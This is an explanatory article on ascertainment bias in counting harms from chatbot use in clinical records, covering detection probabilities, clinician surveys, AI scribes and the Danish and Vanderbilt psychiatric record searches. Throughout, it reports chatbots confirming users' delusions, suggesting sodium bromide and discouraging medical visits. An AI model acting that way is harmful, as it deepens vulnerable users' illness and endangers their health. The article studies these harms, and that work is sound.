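# Ascertainment bias in counting the harms of AI use from clinical records

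## How a harm becomes a counted case

Ascertainment bias is the distortion that occurs when observers are more likely to notice, record or count some cases of a harm than others. It affects every field that counts illness, and it is a serious problem in counting people harmed by artificial intelligence (AI) systems because nobody examines all the users of a chatbot such as ChatGPT at regular intervals. The existing counts come from cases that reached a psychiatrist's notes, a court, a newspaper, an incident database or a company's own chat logs. Each of these is a detection pathway, a route by which a harm comes to be counted, and each picks up some kinds of harm more readily than others. Most of the evidence so far concerns psychiatric harm, especially delusions.

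*New research*, Aarhus University's announcement of a study of Danish psychiatric records, reports 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their illness. The researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients, so the rate was about 7 in 10,000. That rate does not measure the risk of using a chatbot, because the records covered people in psychiatric care whether or not they had ever used one. The researchers searched the records for terms such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", so they could count a harm only if someone had typed one of those terms into the patient's record.

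### The parts of a rate

The number of cases is the numerator. The denominator is the number of people who could have become cases, or the amount of use that could have led to them. For chatbot harms, the denominator should reflect exposure, meaning use of the system that could cause the harm. The unit of exposure can be people, time, conversations or messages. The choice matters because someone who asks for a recipe once a month and someone who talks to a chatbot through the night both count as one user.

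Incidence is the rate of new cases, for example the number per 100,000 people per year. Prevalence is the share of a population that has the condition at a given time or during a given period. A delusion that begins in March and ends in June counts as one new case in that year's incidence, and it adds to the prevalence on every day in between. Chatbot harms are awkward to count this way because many of the reported cases are existing delusions that got worse. The new event in these cases is the worsening, so the case definition, the written rule for what counts as a case, has to specify how much worsening is enough.

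The background rate is the rate at which a condition would occur without the exposure. For example, GLOWM, an online library of women's medicine, reports a calculation that 3.6% of women who took the hormone oestrogen would develop cancer of the womb lining in the ten years from age 50, compared with 0.8% of women who did not. The 0.8% is the background rate. If the drug accounts for the whole difference, about 8 of every 36 such cancers among users would have happened anyway, and a doctor looking at one patient cannot tell whether hers is one of them.

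### From harm to record

In clinical records, a harm has to pass five steps before it becomes a counted case. As a formula:

> recorded cases = true cases × P(person seeks care) × P(AI use comes up) × P(clinician writes it down) × P(search finds the note) × P(reviewer rates it as harm) + false positives

P is the probability of a step, given that all the earlier steps have happened. The second probability therefore applies only to people who have already been harmed and are seeing a doctor. A survey of the general public's willingness to tell a doctor about chatbot use does not measure it. Someone who believes that a chatbot has entrusted them with a secret, for example, may well behave differently from the average respondent.

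Suppose 1,000 people are harmed. The table uses invented numbers to show how losses build up as their cases move through the chain. It covers two scenarios. In the second, clinicians have learned to ask about chatbots, so AI use comes up twice as often.

| Step | Probability | Cases left | Probability, with more asking | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person seeks care | 0.5 | 500 | 0.5 | 500 |
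| AI use comes up | 0.3 | 150 | 0.6 | 300 |
| Clinician writes it down | 0.5 | 75 | 0.5 | 150 |
| Search finds the note | 0.8 | 60 | 0.8 | 120 |
| Reviewer rates it as harm | 0.9 | 54 | 0.9 | 108 |

None of these probabilities is extremely low, yet 946 of the 1,000 cases are lost in the first run. The three steps before the search lose 925 of them. The search and the review, which are the two steps that researchers control and can check, lose only 21. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test or search finds. The search has a respectable sensitivity of 80%, but the sensitivity of the whole chain is 5.4%. A study can therefore report the search's sensitivity accurately without showing readers how few of the harms were counted.

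To work back from the 54 records to the 1,000 true cases, an investigator has to divide by 0.054, which requires knowing all five probabilities. Suppose she is unsure of only two: how often AI use comes up and how often clinicians write it down. If each could be half or double her guess, her estimate ranges from 250 to 4,000 true cases.

### Missed cases, coincidences and uneven detection

Under-ascertainment, counting fewer cases than occurred, is the error people usually have in mind when they call a figure the tip of the iceberg. Comparisons between counts can still be accurate if the share of cases recorded stays the same. If the true number of cases doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 and 5.4% are recorded each time, the recorded count rises from 54 to 108. Both counts are far too low, but their ratio is correct because the 5.4% cancels.

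Coincidences, by contrast, inflate the count. Psychosis has a background rate and chatbots have many users, so some people would develop psychosis while using chatbots even if chatbots were harmless, and a clinician might reasonably note both in the same record. A person becoming manic may also talk to a chatbot all night because of the mania, which can make the chatbot use look like the cause. Either kind of case is a false positive if a reviewer counts it as harm. Adding 20 false positives to the 54 true cases would give a total of 74 and a positive predictive value (the share of flagged cases that are true cases) of 73%.

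Even a highly specific search can produce 20 false positives. Specificity is the share of non-cases that a search correctly leaves out. At 99.9% specificity, a search of 50,000 unaffected patients still flags 50 of them, nearly as many as the true cases in the example. When clinicians ask about chatbots more often, the notes also record more chatbot use that is unrelated to the patient's condition, so the number of false positives is unlikely to stay fixed while the rest of the chain changes.

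A different problem arises when detection varies over time or between groups, because the counts can then differ even if the amount of harm does not. The second run in the table ends with 108 records and the same 1,000 harms. Anyone who saw only the two record totals would conclude that harm had doubled, and could not distinguish this case from one in which it had. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the Danish research, told Aarhus University that part of the rise his group saw in the records was probably due to greater awareness among the staff writing the notes.

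The same thing can manufacture a risk factor. Take 500 harmed patients under thirty and 500 over thirty, and let AI use come up with probability 0.6 among the young, because clinicians expect it of them, and 0.2 among the old. With the other probabilities as before, the records show 54 young cases and 18 old ones. Youth appears to triple the risk when it has no effect at all. In general

> recorded ratio = true ratio × (detection in group A ÷ detection in group B)

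when false positives are few. Equal detection makes the bracket equal to one, however low the detection is. Unequal detection goes straight into the answer, and a larger sample only makes the wrong answer look more precise.

A stricter case definition sometimes helps. *Ascertainment bias*, an entry in the Catalog of Bias, a reference work on errors in health research, describes a review of bicycle helmet studies. A rider with a grazed chin may enter the hospital's records only because she also hit her head, and a helmet makes a head injury less likely. The records could then miss minor facial injuries mainly among helmet wearers, making helmets seem to protect the chin. The reviewers advised counting only facial injuries serious enough to bring a cyclist to an emergency department even without a head injury. Restricting a count of chatbot harms to hospital admissions would similarly reduce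 the bias that comes from who reaches care. The records could still omit chatbot use, since a patient can spend weeks on a ward without mentioning it.

### The oestrogen dispute

Critics can also suspect uneven detection when the harm is real, as they did in the 1970s dispute over oestrogen. IARC's *Estrogen-Only Menopausal Therapy* (2012), a review by the World Health Organization's cancer agency, describes a large rise in use of the hormone during the 1960s and early 1970s and a decline after 1975. That year, two research teams reported that endometrial cancer (cancer of the womb lining) was far more common among users than among other women. According to GLOWM, the risk ratios were 7.6 in the study by Ziel and Finkle and between 4.5 and 7.5 in the study by Smith and colleagues.

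The epidemiologists Alvan Feinstein and Ralph Horwitz accepted the association but disputed that oestrogen caused the cancer. Oestrogen can make the womb bleed. The bleeding sends a woman to her doctor, who investigates and finds a small tumour that would have gone undetected in a woman who never took the drug. Doctors might also watch women on hormones more closely. Either way, the drug would raise the chance of a diagnosis without raising the chance of cancer. Some evidence supported this explanation, since most of the studies had found a larger excess of early cancers than of invasive ones. That pattern would be expected if oestrogen were revealing tumours rather than causing them.

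Samuel Shapiro and colleagues studied women who had stopped taking oestrogen, because the two explanations implied different results for them. Columbia University's *Bias Study*, a teaching text that includes Shapiro's account, describes the design. The team interviewed 149 women aged 50 to 69 who were newly admitted to hospital with endometrial cancer, along with women in the same hospitals for conditions unrelated to oestrogen. Tablets last taken years ago do not cause bleeding today, so if bleeding explained the excess, former users should not have shown one. But they did have one, and their risk rose with the length of earlier use.

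Shapiro conceded that his figures on late cancers were sparse, and according to the synopsis in the Columbia University text, the result for women who had stopped taking oestrogen at least five years earlier was not statistically significant. After later studies supplied more data, IARC concluded that oestrogen-only therapy causes endometrial cancer, that the risk grows with duration of use, and that some excess risk persists for more than ten years after a woman stops. One study in its review found that longer users had more tumours at every level of aggressiveness, with the largest increase in the least aggressive. Extra detection may therefore have added to a real effect.

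*The epidemic of endometrial cancer* (Jick, Walker and Rothman, 1980) estimated that oestrogen caused more than 15,000 American cases between 1971 and 1975, and reported that incidence fell across the country after oestrogen sales dropped in 1976. The fall is limited evidence that the drug caused cancer, because fewer women taking it would also have meant less bleeding, fewer investigations and fewer silent tumours found, as Feinstein and Horwitz could have predicted. Shapiro's former users were a better test because only the causal explanation predicted an excess of cancer among them.

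Chatbots might unmask illness in the same way, since they leave transcripts that a worried relative can read and bring to a clinic. But the test on former users may not work here. A tumour remains after a patient stops taking the drug that caused it, whereas a delusion fed by a chatbot might fade once the conversations stop. Former users would then have no excess of illness under either explanation, so studying them would not show which one is correct.

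### How "AI psychosis" came to notice

People suspected that chatbots could worsen delusions well before anyone counted cases. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* describes how Østergaard tried ChatGPT and similar systems and had a "gut feeling" that they could be risky for people prone to delusions. He raised the concern in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in August 2023, before he had any cases to report. Then chatbot users, and especially their relatives, began writing to him. Newspapers began covering the issue in 2025. That August, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a 56-year-old man with a history of mental illness whose paranoid beliefs ChatGPT appeared to have confirmed, with a fatal outcome. Østergaard thought such outcomes were very rare and that less serious delusions made up many more of the accounts, which suggests that press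 coverage selects for the most severe cases.

The press also supplied the name "AI psychosis", according to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an April 2026 article on chatbot safety. The term is an informal label for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen in connection with chatbot use. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, a December 2025 viewpoint, uses it only as a description and proposes no new diagnosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, an August 2026 literature review, also states that it is not an established diagnosis. Because there is no diagnostic code to look up, researchers have to search the free text of electronic health records for whatever words clinicians used.

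Research has lagged behind news coverage. In *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) screened 3,137 articles and kept 119, of which seven dealt with AI psychosis. Six of the seven were conceptual, and the other tested chatbots on invented scenarios. As late as June 2026, the clinical report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* described itself as one of the first to publish what patient and chatbot had written to each other. In early 2023 a psychiatrist had little reason to ask a deluded patient about ChatGPT, but by late 2025 any psychiatrist who followed the news had a reason to ask. A series of records that spans both dates therefore mixes changes in the harm with changes in how often psychiatrists asked about it.

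## What patients disclose and clinicians write down

Clinicians can ask about chatbot use only if the patient comes in, and chatbot use can affect whether the patient does. Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Generative AI use before medical visits*, surveyed 1,044 Polish adults, recruited mainly through Instagram. Of the 519 who had used AI before a medical visit, 27.7% had at some point given up a visit because the AI's answer suggested they did not need one. AI had delayed the decision to contact a doctor for 18.7% and hastened it for 35.5%. Instagram users who volunteer for a survey about AI are a poor guide to which effect is larger among Polish adults in general. The study also did not check how many of the abandoned visits were medically necessary.

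The evidence on mental health care is also mixed. Ueda (2026) found that 28.4% of 511 people who had ever seen a mental health professional thought they went less often since taking up AI tools for the same purpose. People with suicidal thoughts were more likely to be heavy users, with an adjusted odds ratio of 2.42 (a ratio of 1 would mean no difference). Some of the people at greatest risk may therefore be seeing clinicians less often. But *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, found more chatbot use among those who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the past six months. Of this group, 27.7% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, compared with 19.2% of the whole sample.

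So clinics probably see a disproportionate share of young chatbot users. Whether they also see a disproportionate share of those who are harmed depends partly on whether other people notice the harm. The man in the British case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis* came to the emergency department with his partner and a friend, who had watched him behave strangely for about a week. Someone who lives alone and has a less obvious delusion has nobody at home to notice it and bring them in.

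### Asking and telling

Asking patients about AI use is still mostly a recommendation, not routine practice. Michigan Public's *How are you using AI?* (2026) describes a paper in *JAMA Psychiatry* in which Shaddy Saba and William Weeks urge mental health professionals to ask about it much as they ask about sleep or alcohol. Cami Winkelspecht, a psychologist interviewed for the story, was considering adding such a question to her intake form. In August 2026, *The Parallel Consultation* still described AI use as outside the standard intake questions. A chatbot therefore usually comes up only if the patient mentions it or the clinician happens to ask.

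Most patients who use chatbots for mental health support do not tell their therapist. Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, surveyed Belgians who used chatbots this way. Of 111 members of the public who were in treatment at the time, 71 (64%) had not told their therapist. The figure was 88% among people whose treatment had ended, but that number is less useful because most respondents had started using chatbots within the past year, so some must have finished therapy before they started.

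In the Polish survey, 82.5% of those who had used AI before a visit answered "No" when asked whether they had told their doctor. Some may never have gone to the doctor, since the questionnaire did not confirm that a visit followed. Those who answered "No" could choose several reasons, and 87.9% chose fear of a negative reaction, 72.7% chose reluctance to undermine the doctor's authority, and only 30.4% said the doctor had not asked. A question on an intake form would address the last reason, but it might do little for a patient who expects a scolding, which is presumably why Saba recommends asking with curiosity and without judgement.

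Of the young Americans who had used chatbots for mental health advice, 63.3% had told nobody. Another 16.4% had told a trusted adult, but McBain and colleagues grouped parents, teachers and physicians in that category, so the share who told a physician is unknown. Users who had recently discussed their mental health with a physician were about as likely as other users to have told someone about the chatbot (adjusted odds ratio 1.01), but the wide confidence interval (0.43 to 2.35) does not rule out a sizeable difference in either direction.

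All three surveys cover ordinary use, and patients who are harmed could be more or less likely to disclose their use. The British patient gave the chatbot's advice as a reason for refusing an antipsychotic drug, and his partner told staff about his long, emotional conversations with it, so his doctors almost certainly knew about them. But a patient who hides suicidal thoughts from a therapist has the same reason to hide chatbot conversations about them. Tom Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, told the reporter that people tell chatbots what they cannot tell others for fear of judgement.

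### What earns a line in the notes

Nobody seems to have measured how often clinicians hear about chatbot use and leave it out of the record, but their incentives are fairly clear. They write notes to explain their decisions and to inform whoever sees the patient next. The British team wrote "no ChatGPT" into a care plan because staff had to enforce it. Winkelspecht has much less reason to write anything down when her young clients and their parents ask how to use AI for brainstorming without breaking a school's honour code.

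This selection distorts any estimate of risk based on the notes alone. Suppose 1,000 patients have told their clinicians that they use chatbots, and the use has harmed 20 of them. If clinicians write down half of the harmful use and 5% of the harmless use, the notes contain 10 harmful mentions and 49 harmless ones. Harm then appears in 17% of the mentions, although it happened to only 2% of the users. The patients with harmless mentions cannot serve as the denominator, because clinicians did not record most of the harmless use.

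Slow harms are harder to record than sudden ones. Dependence on a chatbot has no obvious start and seldom requires a decision about admission or medication. The patient may also regard it as help. About four in five of the Belgian public sample found their conversations helpful, and 44 of the 276 had them daily. A therapist could not tell from those facts alone which of the 44 were dependent. Identifying them would take months of watching what each person had stopped doing, and a judgement about when a habit becomes a problem. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026), a summary of interviews by the *New York Times*, describes clinicians who do make that judgement and treat heavy chatbot use as an addiction.

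### Harms under another name

Researchers often count medical cases using diagnostic codes instead of reading the notes. Clinicians and hospitals assign these codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which appears to have no code specific to harm from AI. In the United States, a federal committee considers proposals for new codes. The agenda in CDC's *ICD-10 Coordination and Maintenance Committee Virtual Meeting* (2026) included electric shock drowning and the adverse effects of kratom, a plant-based drug. Its alphabetical list had no entry under "artificial intelligence" or "chatbot", though a proposal could be listed under another heading.

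Existing diagnostic codes don't record a chatbot's role, even when clinicians know about it. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, describe a 26-year-old medical professional who came to believe that she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. She had slept very little and was taking a prescribed stimulant. Her doctors read the chat logs, concluded that the chatbot had helped to form the delusion, and discharged her with a diagnosis of "unspecified psychosis". The British patient, who had taken psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine, was diagnosed with a substance-induced manic episode. That diagnosis fits his doctors' view that the drugs were the more likely cause, but a count by diagnosis would put him among the drug cases and miss the chatbot's role.

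Physical harms can go unrecorded in the same way. Pierre and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk of a patient who became psychotic after taking sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion. Bromism, or bromide poisoning, fully explains such an illness medically, so the chatbot enters the record only if someone asks why the patient took bromide and writes down the answer. Even then the case is hard to classify, because the bromide produced the symptoms, whereas in the usual account of AI psychosis the conversation itself feeds the delusion. The case would count under a definition that covered any harm from chatbot advice, but not under one limited to delusions that a chatbot reinforced.

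More ordinary advice is even harder to trace in clinical records. In the Polish survey, 377 people had changed their health behaviour in connection with AI use without first consulting a doctor, and 56 of them had stopped taking a medicine. If one of those 56 relapses, the notes will probably mention the missed tablets but not the AI. Similarly, if a chatbot's reassurance delays a cancer diagnosis, the doctor records a late-stage cancer. To attribute the delay to the chatbot, someone would have to work out when the patient first noticed the symptom and what would have happened without the reassurance.

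### Asking the clinicians

A survey of clinicians can capture cases that they remember but never wrote down, but it introduces new selection effects. The largest such survey is in the American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists warn of a sycophancy trap*, reports that the association drew names from state licensing lists and its own membership database and emailed 22,455 psychologists in April 2026. After it removed duplicates and dead addresses, 19,727 remained, of whom 1,242 (6.3%) completed the survey after up to five reminders.

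Of the psychologists who replied, 77% had patients who talked with them about using AI for mental health purposes. The survey also found that 36% had patients who were becoming dependent on a chatbot and 15% had patients who were developing distorted thinking or delusions. These last two figures appear to cover only psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, so the 15% represents at most about 186 psychologists. Dependence is the harm clinicians are least likely to record in their notes, but when asked, psychologists reported it more than twice as often as distorted thinking.

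The 15% item is worded broadly, since distorted thinking can mean the exaggerated pessimism of ordinary depression, which is far from a psychotic delusion. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reported the finding as "delusional thinking" alone. Almost all the psychologists (97%) also agreed that chatbots may reinforce negative behaviour or delusional beliefs, but that is an opinion about what could happen, and a psychologist could hold it without having seen a case.

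A smaller survey has a worse problem, because it describes the same result in two different ways. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* covers 97 submissions from the society's members in January and February 2026. The question was whether they had treated anyone whose beliefs or symptoms AI had influenced, and 31 of the 93 who answered are listed as having encountered such a person. But the write-up describes these 31 as having encountered someone using AI for mental health purposes, either directly or through a close colleague. The one-in-three figure cannot measure AI-influenced symptoms, chatbot use and colleagues' anecdotes all at once. Members of a society devoted to digital psychiatry are also more likely than most clinicians to look for such cases.

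The *New York Times* interviewed more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, whose accounts were overwhelmingly negative, according to Becker's Behavioral Health. A psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center described seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after sustained conversations with AI. A forensic psychiatrist in California had evaluated about 30 people facing violent felony charges in a year, and in two of them chatbot use had intensified delusions before the alleged crimes. Unlike the psychologist's account, hers includes a denominator, but the numbers are so small that the 95% confidence interval for the proportion runs from about 2% to 21%. People charged with violent felonies are also a very unusual group of chatbot users.

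Interviews like these are good evidence that such cases occur and of what they look like, but combining them with other reports can mean counting one patient twice. One case in the newspaper's interviews was a healthcare professional on medication for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder who thought her dead brother was communicating through "digital footprints". She is almost certainly the woman in the report by Pierre and colleagues.

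### From clinicians to patients

It is tempting to read "15% of psychologists have seen a case" as something close to a rate of harm. Suppose that each clinician sees n patients and that each patient independently has a probability p of being a case that the clinician recognises. Then

> share of clinicians with at least one case = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 15% of clinicians report having seen at least one case, the implied rate depends on how many patients each clinician has seen. It is about 4 recognised cases per 1,000 patients if every clinician has seen 40 patients, and about 0.25 per 1,000 if every clinician has seen 640, a sixteenfold difference. Asking clinicians only whether they have seen any case does not establish how many patients they have seen.

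The share of clinicians who have ever seen a case also grows the longer they practise with chatbots around, even if the rate of cases is constant. If 1 in every 1,000 patients is a recognised case and each clinician sees 50 new patients a year, 4.9% of clinicians will have seen a case after one year and 13.9% after three. Surveys at those two points would seem to show an epidemic even though the rate had not changed.

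Real cases are not spread evenly across clinicians either. The Vanderbilt psychologist with seven patients would contribute one "yes", the same as a colleague with one. The woman who believed she was talking to her brother went into hospital twice and saw an outpatient psychiatrist in between, so several clinicians could truthfully answer "yes" because of her.

Survey results also depend on who replies. If clinicians who have seen a case are three times as likely to complete a survey as those who have not, a true share of 5.6% will appear as 15%. With a completion rate of 6.3%, a difference in response of that size is plausible and hard to rule out. Asking each clinician how many cases and how many patients they saw in a fixed period would give a rate of cases per patient, but it would not correct for who replies or for the cases they fail to recognise.

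### When software writes the notes

Clinical notes are changing as some clinicians use ambient AI scribes, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Castro, McCoy and colleagues (2026) compared 20,302 notes from annual check-ups at two academic health systems in Massachusetts in *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*. They matched visits with an AI scribe to three other groups on age, sex, race and earlier depression diagnosis. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to score every note from 0 to 10 for symptoms in six areas of mental functioning.

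| | AI scribe | Human scribe | No scribe, same period | No scribe, previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters | 13,629 | 16,252 | 7,932 | 7,489 |
| Negative emotion score | 2.05 | 1.79 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| Arousal and sleep score | 2.84 | 2.43 | 2.05 | 2.03 |
| Depression code at the visit | 9% | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| Depression code, antidepressant or referral | 14% | 17% | 17% | 16% |
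| Adjusted odds ratio for the row above | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1 (reference) | 0.94 |

Scores were highest with the AI scribe in all six areas, even though patients' self-reported scores on a standard depression questionnaire averaged 1.2 in every group. Notes written without a scribe barely changed from one year to the next, so a general change in how doctors write does not explain the difference. Length alone does not explain it either, because human scribes' notes were the longest but scored lower.

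Clinicians who used an AI scribe were nonetheless less likely to act on the symptoms. Their visits had lower odds of a depression code, an antidepressant prescription or a mental health referral than visits without a scribe (odds ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.95). Visits with a human scribe showed no clear difference (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.11). Castro and colleagues suggest that automating the notes may make clinicians less active, as autopilot can erode a pilot's skills. But they did not assign scribes at random, and the doctors who adopted them early may have differed from the rest. GPT-4o may also find more symptoms in notes that another language model has drafted.

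If the pattern holds for chatbot harms, a search of the free text would find more symptoms each year as scribes spread, while a count of diagnostic codes from the same hospital might fall, even if the patients had not changed. Scribes could also record passing remarks that a busy doctor would have left out, many of them about harmless use. In the earlier example, if the notes included half of the harmless use instead of 5%, the harmful share of mentions would drop from 17% to 2%, and chatbots would appear to have become much safer. Castro and colleagues did not look for mentions of chatbots, so the size of any such effect is a guess.

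Most of this change may still be to come in psychiatric notes. The American Psychiatric Association's *How AI is Being Used in Psychiatry* (2026), a survey of more than 2,000 psychiatrists in the United States and Canada early that year, found that 20% used AI for clinical note-taking. Castro and colleagues could identify AI-scribed visits because the notes documented the patient's consent to the software. Where other hospitals also document this consent, researchers could count scribed and unscribed notes separately and check whether recorded harm rises in both.

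## Searching psychiatric records for chatbot harms

Two research groups have each searched a whole health system's notes for chatbot harms and published a count. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, 2026) reported 38 patients in Denmark. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reported 28 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The Danish count is more than five times as high per patient searched, mostly because the two groups counted different things.

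| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Patients | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| Text | 10,712,856 notes | 578,058 records |
| Search terms | "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and variants | AI-related keywords, including "AI" |
| Diagnosis needed | None in particular | Psychotic disorder |
| Harm counted | Any possible contribution to mental illness | Worsening of psychosis |
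| Cases | 38 | 28 |
| Cases per 10,000 patients | 7.0 | 1.3 |

### The Danish search

The Psychiatric Services of the Central Denmark Region provide inpatient, outpatient and emergency care in an area of about 1.4 million people. Olsen and colleagues included everyone who had at least one contact with these services between 1 September 2022 and 12 June 2025. Staff wrote about 198 notes per patient in that time. The researchers searched all the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variants of each, a method their group had already used to study how the COVID-19 pandemic and the Russian invasion of Ukraine affected patients.

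The search found 181 notes about 126 of the 53,974 patients, so only 0.23% had any mention of a chatbot in their records, harmful or harmless. Actual use must have been far more common. If 10% of the patients had used a chatbot, the notes would mention it for about one user in 43. Some patients had almost no chance of a mention, because the study period began three months before the release of ChatGPT and the total includes people whose only contact with psychiatric services was in those months.

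The search terms also limited what the researchers could find. They asked ChatGPT for likely misspellings and used its list. *Natural Language Processing Applied to Psychiatric Clinical Notes* (Rao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 101 studies, describes a more careful routine in which researchers start from expert knowledge or a standard medical vocabulary and then refine the list with specialists. The Danish list contains "ChatGBT" twice, so it has 21 different terms, not 22. It also includes "Chat GTP" but not "ChatGTP".

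A bigger limitation is that ChatGPT is the only chatbot on the list. Olsen and colleagues chose it because it dominated the market and because Danes seemed to use its name for chatbots in general. But the search would miss a nurse's note that a patient spent every night talking to "an AI" or to a character on Character.AI.

The Vanderbilt data give a rough idea of how many cases the Danish search terms could miss. In the preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, "ChatGPT" was the matching keyword for 15 of the 28 patients with AI psychosis (53.6%). Of the other 13, who were found through other keywords, the Danish terms would have found only those whose notes contained "chatbot". The fraction missed could differ in Denmark, because Danish clinicians may use different words from American ones.

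A keyword match is also hard to interpret until someone reads the note. As *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* points out, mental health notes often convey important information in indirect or negated language. The search would match the instruction "no ChatGPT" in the British patient's care plan, but it would also match a note that a patient had never heard of ChatGPT.

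Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen therefore read all 181 notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They counted a case if chatbot use "potentially contributes to psychopathology". Their examples included stimulating delusions or mania, compulsive checking, an excessive focus on calories in someone with an eating disorder, and questions about suicide methods. This threshold is low, since a patient who asked about suicide methods would count even if the chatbot refused to answer. The researchers did not report how often they agreed before discussing the notes.

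They sorted the 38 cases by main symptom type. Delusions accounted for 11, suicidality or self-harm for six and eating disorders for five. The other 16 were spread over seven categories, including mania, obsessions and depression, each with fewer than five patients. The researchers could not give exact numbers for these categories or describe individual cases, because doing so could identify someone. Danish privacy law also prevents them from sharing the data, so outsiders cannot recheck the notes against a stricter case definition.

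The notes described seemingly constructive use by 32 patients, such as learning about their illness or relieving loneliness, and practical use by another 20. The harmful, constructive and practical groups together include at most 90 of the 126 patients, or fewer if any patient belongs to more than one. At least 36 patients therefore had a search term in their notes but no described use that fitted any of the three groups.

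Olsen and colleagues warn against treating the count as a rate of harm. Nobody had systematically asked the patients about chatbots and the search was narrow, so the results "do not speak to the incidence rate". They also point out that nobody knows what would have happened to the 38 patients without a chatbot. The study supports the more modest conclusion that clinicians in an ordinary psychiatric service had described dozens of cases in which chatbot use might have contributed to a patient's symptoms.

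### The Vanderbilt search

Bergson and colleagues extracted progress notes for patients who had received behavioural health care and had AI-related keywords in their records. The preprint gives "ChatGPT" and "AI" as examples. "AI" covers chatbots of every brand, but doctors also use it as an abbreviation for adrenal insufficiency and for aromatase inhibitors, a group of breast cancer drugs. The notes were dated from 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's release, to 15 April 2026. Many American hospitals file admission histories and discharge summaries separately from progress notes, so the search may have missed some of the most detailed accounts of how patients became ill.

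The researchers kept only patients with a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder, and two raters discarded the accidental matches. That left 187 encounters with 73 patients, whom the raters divided into three groups:

- AI psychosis (28 patients): the patient had used a chatbot in a way that made the psychosis worse.
- Neutral interaction (17 patients): the patient had used AI for something unrelated, such as finding recipes.
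- AI-related psychotic content (28 patients): AI featured in a delusion, but the notes did not document chatbot use.

Keeping a separate group for records with AI-related content is a sensible precaution against counting every delusion about AI as a chatbot harm. People with psychosis have built the technology of their time into their delusions for more than a century, according to the review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*. Some patients would probably have delusions about AI today even if they had never used a chatbot.

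Requiring a psychosis diagnosis excludes most other kinds of harm. If a chatbot encouraged someone with anorexia to eat less, or gave a depressed patient information about suicide methods, the case would not count unless the patient also had a psychotic disorder. A similar rule in Denmark would probably have removed the five eating disorder cases, the six involving suicidality or self-harm, and many of the 16 in smaller categories.

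The two rates differ largely because the Danish count includes patients without delusions. Counting only the 11 patients with delusions lowers the Danish rate from 7.0 to 2.0 per 10,000 patients, much closer to Vanderbilt's 1.3. With so few cases, chance alone could account for the remaining difference. The similarity could also be a coincidence, since the hospitals treated different populations and the studies used different search terms.

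### How well the raters agreed

The Vanderbilt raters agreed 86.1% of the time, and a third researcher, Julia Sheffield, settled the rest. That percentage fits 161 agreements across the 187 encounters, which would have left 26 for her to decide. But two people who assigned categories at random would also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

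A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Bergson and colleagues did not report kappa, but their results allow a rough estimate. If both raters used the three groups in proportion to the final counts, they would agree by chance about 35% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.79, or fairly good agreement.

The researchers also sorted the 28 AI psychosis cases by the chatbot's role. They rated it an amplifier of existing symptoms in 18 cases, the object of the delusion in six and a catalyst of new symptoms in three. They placed no cases in the fourth category, a coauthor that develops a harmful story with the user, and one case fitted none of the four. Agreement between raters was 83.3%, almost as high as before. But they would agree about 47% of the time by chance, because most cases were in one category. The estimated kappa is only about 0.68,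 so the split between amplifiers and catalysts is less reliable than the percentage suggests.

Agreement between raters also cannot correct for what the clinician left out, because two raters can read the same incomplete note and reach the same wrong conclusion.

### What the 0.013% refers to

The study's headline figure of 0.013% is 28 cases divided by 215,712 patients, but it is unclear who those patients are. In the results, Bergson and colleagues describe the figure as a share of people receiving mental health care. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) interprets it the same way. The methods section, however, describes extracting notes only from patients whose records contained AI-related keywords. Read literally, that description would limit the 215,712 to patients with a keyword match.

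The number of records does not show whether the count includes all of the patients' records or only those that matched a keyword. It averages only 2.7 records per patient over more than three years, compared with 198 notes per patient in Denmark. A keyword search could explain the low average, but the two hospitals may also count records differently. However, 215,712 patients is a lot for a keyword search to find, unless it matched the letters "ai" inside words such as "pain" and "daily".

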